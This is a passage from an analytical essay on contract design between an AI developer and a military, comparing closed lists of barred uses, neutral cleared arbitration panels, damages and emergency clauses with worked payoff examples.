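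Deposits offer weaker protection, but a court is more likely to enforce them. Aghion and colleagues show that parties can allocate bargaining power through penalties for delay or through a deposit returned without interest. Suppose each side deposits 20 with a third party when a dispute begins and gets it back when the dispute ends. At 5 percent interest, each loses 1 for every year of delay. This gives both a reason to settle, although a government can ignore the loss more easily than a small supplier can.

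### A cleared neutral panel

Courts are too slow to rule on what a military may do next week, so the two sides could appoint a panel of three people with security clearances, one chosen by each side and the third acceptable to both. The panel would decide only whether a planned use is on the list, not whether the operation is wise. It could rule on types of mission while the military is still planning them, and would have a day or two to answer urgent questions. In a similar arrangement, a group of outsiders with clearances has since 2015 advised the secret US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance.

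A panel requires the military to share operational plans with people outside its control. The state also keeps some power over the panel, because it grants and can withdraw members' security clearances, and courts rarely review those decisions. To limit that power, the contract could name substitute members in advance and keep the contested use blocked until the panel is full.

US agencies can accept binding arbitration only after issuing guidance on it in consultation with the attorney general, and each agreement must state a maximum award. Agencies must also consider avoiding arbitration when a dispute involves important questions of government policy, as disputes over autonomous weapons do. A cautious department might therefore agree only to an advisory panel. Even an advisory ruling would help the developer, because a military that ignored it would find it harder to claim in court that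 it had misunderstood the list.

### Four contracts compared

At a price of 15, the main alternatives in the numerical example compare as follows.

| Contract | Military | Developer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may halt all service | 38 | 5 | 43 |
| Any lawful use; the developer refuses to sign | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Closed list with a continuity guarantee | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| The same, with a panel that wrongly allows 20 percent of contested uses | 46 | 1 | 47 |

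The chance that a contested use arises and the panel wrongly allows it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent. This raises the military's expected return by 0.02 × 50 = 1 and lowers the developer's by 0.02 × 200 = 4. The developer stays only if the panel wrongly allows at most 25 percent of contested uses, the same limit as when the military interprets the ban.

The contract without a panel looks better in the table only because the figures leave out disputes over what the list means. If the military interpreted the list itself and wrongly decided half of the contested cases in its own favor, the developer would expect to lose 5 and would not sign. A panel that is wrong 20 percent of the time is much better, and the two sides can share the cost of its mistakes through a higher price. At a price of 17, the military nets 44 and the developer nets 3.

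A panel can also make the opposite mistake and block ordinary work. If it blocks a share f of that work, the military nets 46 − 100f, which drops to its fallback of 30 when f is 16 percent. The two sides should therefore measure both kinds of error when they decide whether to keep the panel.

### When any lawful use is the better contract

If the price can change, the question is which contract gives the two sides more to divide. Compared with a closed list that works perfectly, unrestricted use changes their combined return by

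p(v − c),

where p is the chance that the contested use comes up, v is its value to the military and c is its cost to the developer. In the original example this is 0.1 × (50 − 200) = −15. Any lawful use is the better contract for the two sides whenever v is greater than c.

| Change to the example | Together, closed list | Together, any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 |
| The use costs the developer only 20 | 50 | 53 |
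| The use is worth 500 to the military | 50 | 80 |
| The use has a 2 percent chance of coming up | 50 | 47 |
| A vague list keeps the military from 20 percent of its ordinary work | 30 | 35 |

If the use costs the developer only 20, both sides can do better than under the closed list. At a price of 18, the developer nets 18 − 10 − 2 = 6 and the military nets 47, compared with 5 and 45. A developer with mild objections should therefore accept any lawful use and charge slightly more for it. The public could still be worse off if most of the harm fell on outsiders.

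If the contested use has only a 2 percent chance of coming up, the developer nets 1 from an "any lawful use" contract even at the original price of 15, so it might sign while objecting to the use as strongly as before. Its signature may therefore show only that it thinks the use is unlikely. The two sides together would still be 3 better off with the closed list.

The vague list is a more practical concern, because staff who cannot tell where a ban begins will avoid lawful work that comes close to it. If the military loses more than 10 percent of its ordinary work this way, it does better to pay 30 for unrestricted use, which nets it 35 and lets the developer break even. Running a panel also costs money, as does checking several developers' lists before a joint operation. The closed list is worth keeping only if the lost work and these expenses total less than 15. A developer can help keep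 the total down by listing only uses it strongly objects to.

These contract terms can make a refusal right easier for the military to accept, but they do not give it a reason to accept unwanted limits if a rival offers an equally good model without those limits.

### An emergency that the list did not foresee

Suppose an enemy attacks a base with hundreds of small drones, too quickly for people to approve each shot. The contract bars autonomous weapons with an exception for missiles, but nobody anticipated drone swarms. As in the earlier example of an emergency, the barred use is now worth 500 to the military and would cost the developer 200. A list that allows no exceptions could also get soldiers killed.

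Damages set in advance let a commander act when there is no time to ask for a waiver. If the contract sets them at 200, the military can break the ban to defend the base, pay the damages, and still gain 300. It has no reason to break the ban openly for a use worth only 50. Under specific performance, the military would need the developer's consent to break the ban.

But a commander who spends public money may not treat 200 as a real cost. The payment also gives the developer a financial interest in emergencies, which the rule against paid waivers was meant to avoid. The contract could instead send the money to an independent fund for people harmed by the operation. The money should not go to the Treasury, because the government would then be paying itself.

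A written emergency clause would control the exception better than damages alone. It could require a named senior official to approve the use in writing and limit the approval to one threat and 72 hours. For attacks that develop within minutes, the official could approve a defensive plan in advance. The panel would review each use afterward, and the department would report it to Congress. Suppose the contested use has a 10 percent chance of coming up, including a 1 percent chance of a genuine emergency. If the military pays 200 to the fund for each emergency use, its expected return rises by 0.01 × 300 = 3, to 48. The developer's expected return falls by 0.01 × 200 = 2, to 3, so it still signs.

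The developer must also consider that the military may declare false emergencies. It can accept at most a 2.5 percent total chance that the barred use goes ahead, and genuine emergencies account for 1 percentage point of that. It should therefore refuse the clause if it expects the military to declare an emergency in more than one in six of the other contested cases.

An unreliable model is also no safer in an emergency. Suppose the model has a 60 percent chance of stopping the drones, which is worth 500, and a 40 percent chance of firing on friendly aircraft, a loss of 400 to the military. The expected value of using it is 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 400 = 140, less than the developer's loss of 200 from its use. Without good information about how the model fails, the commander would probably overestimate its value. The clause should therefore require the developer to share what it knows about such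 failures before any emergency. During an attack, that information would be more useful to commanders than a telephone number to call for permission.

Mass surveillance needs a stricter clause because the threats that seem to justify it can last for years. An official could keep renewing a 72-hour exception until it became an ordinary program. The contract could allow one short exception for mass surveillance and require the panel's approval, or a new law, for any extension.
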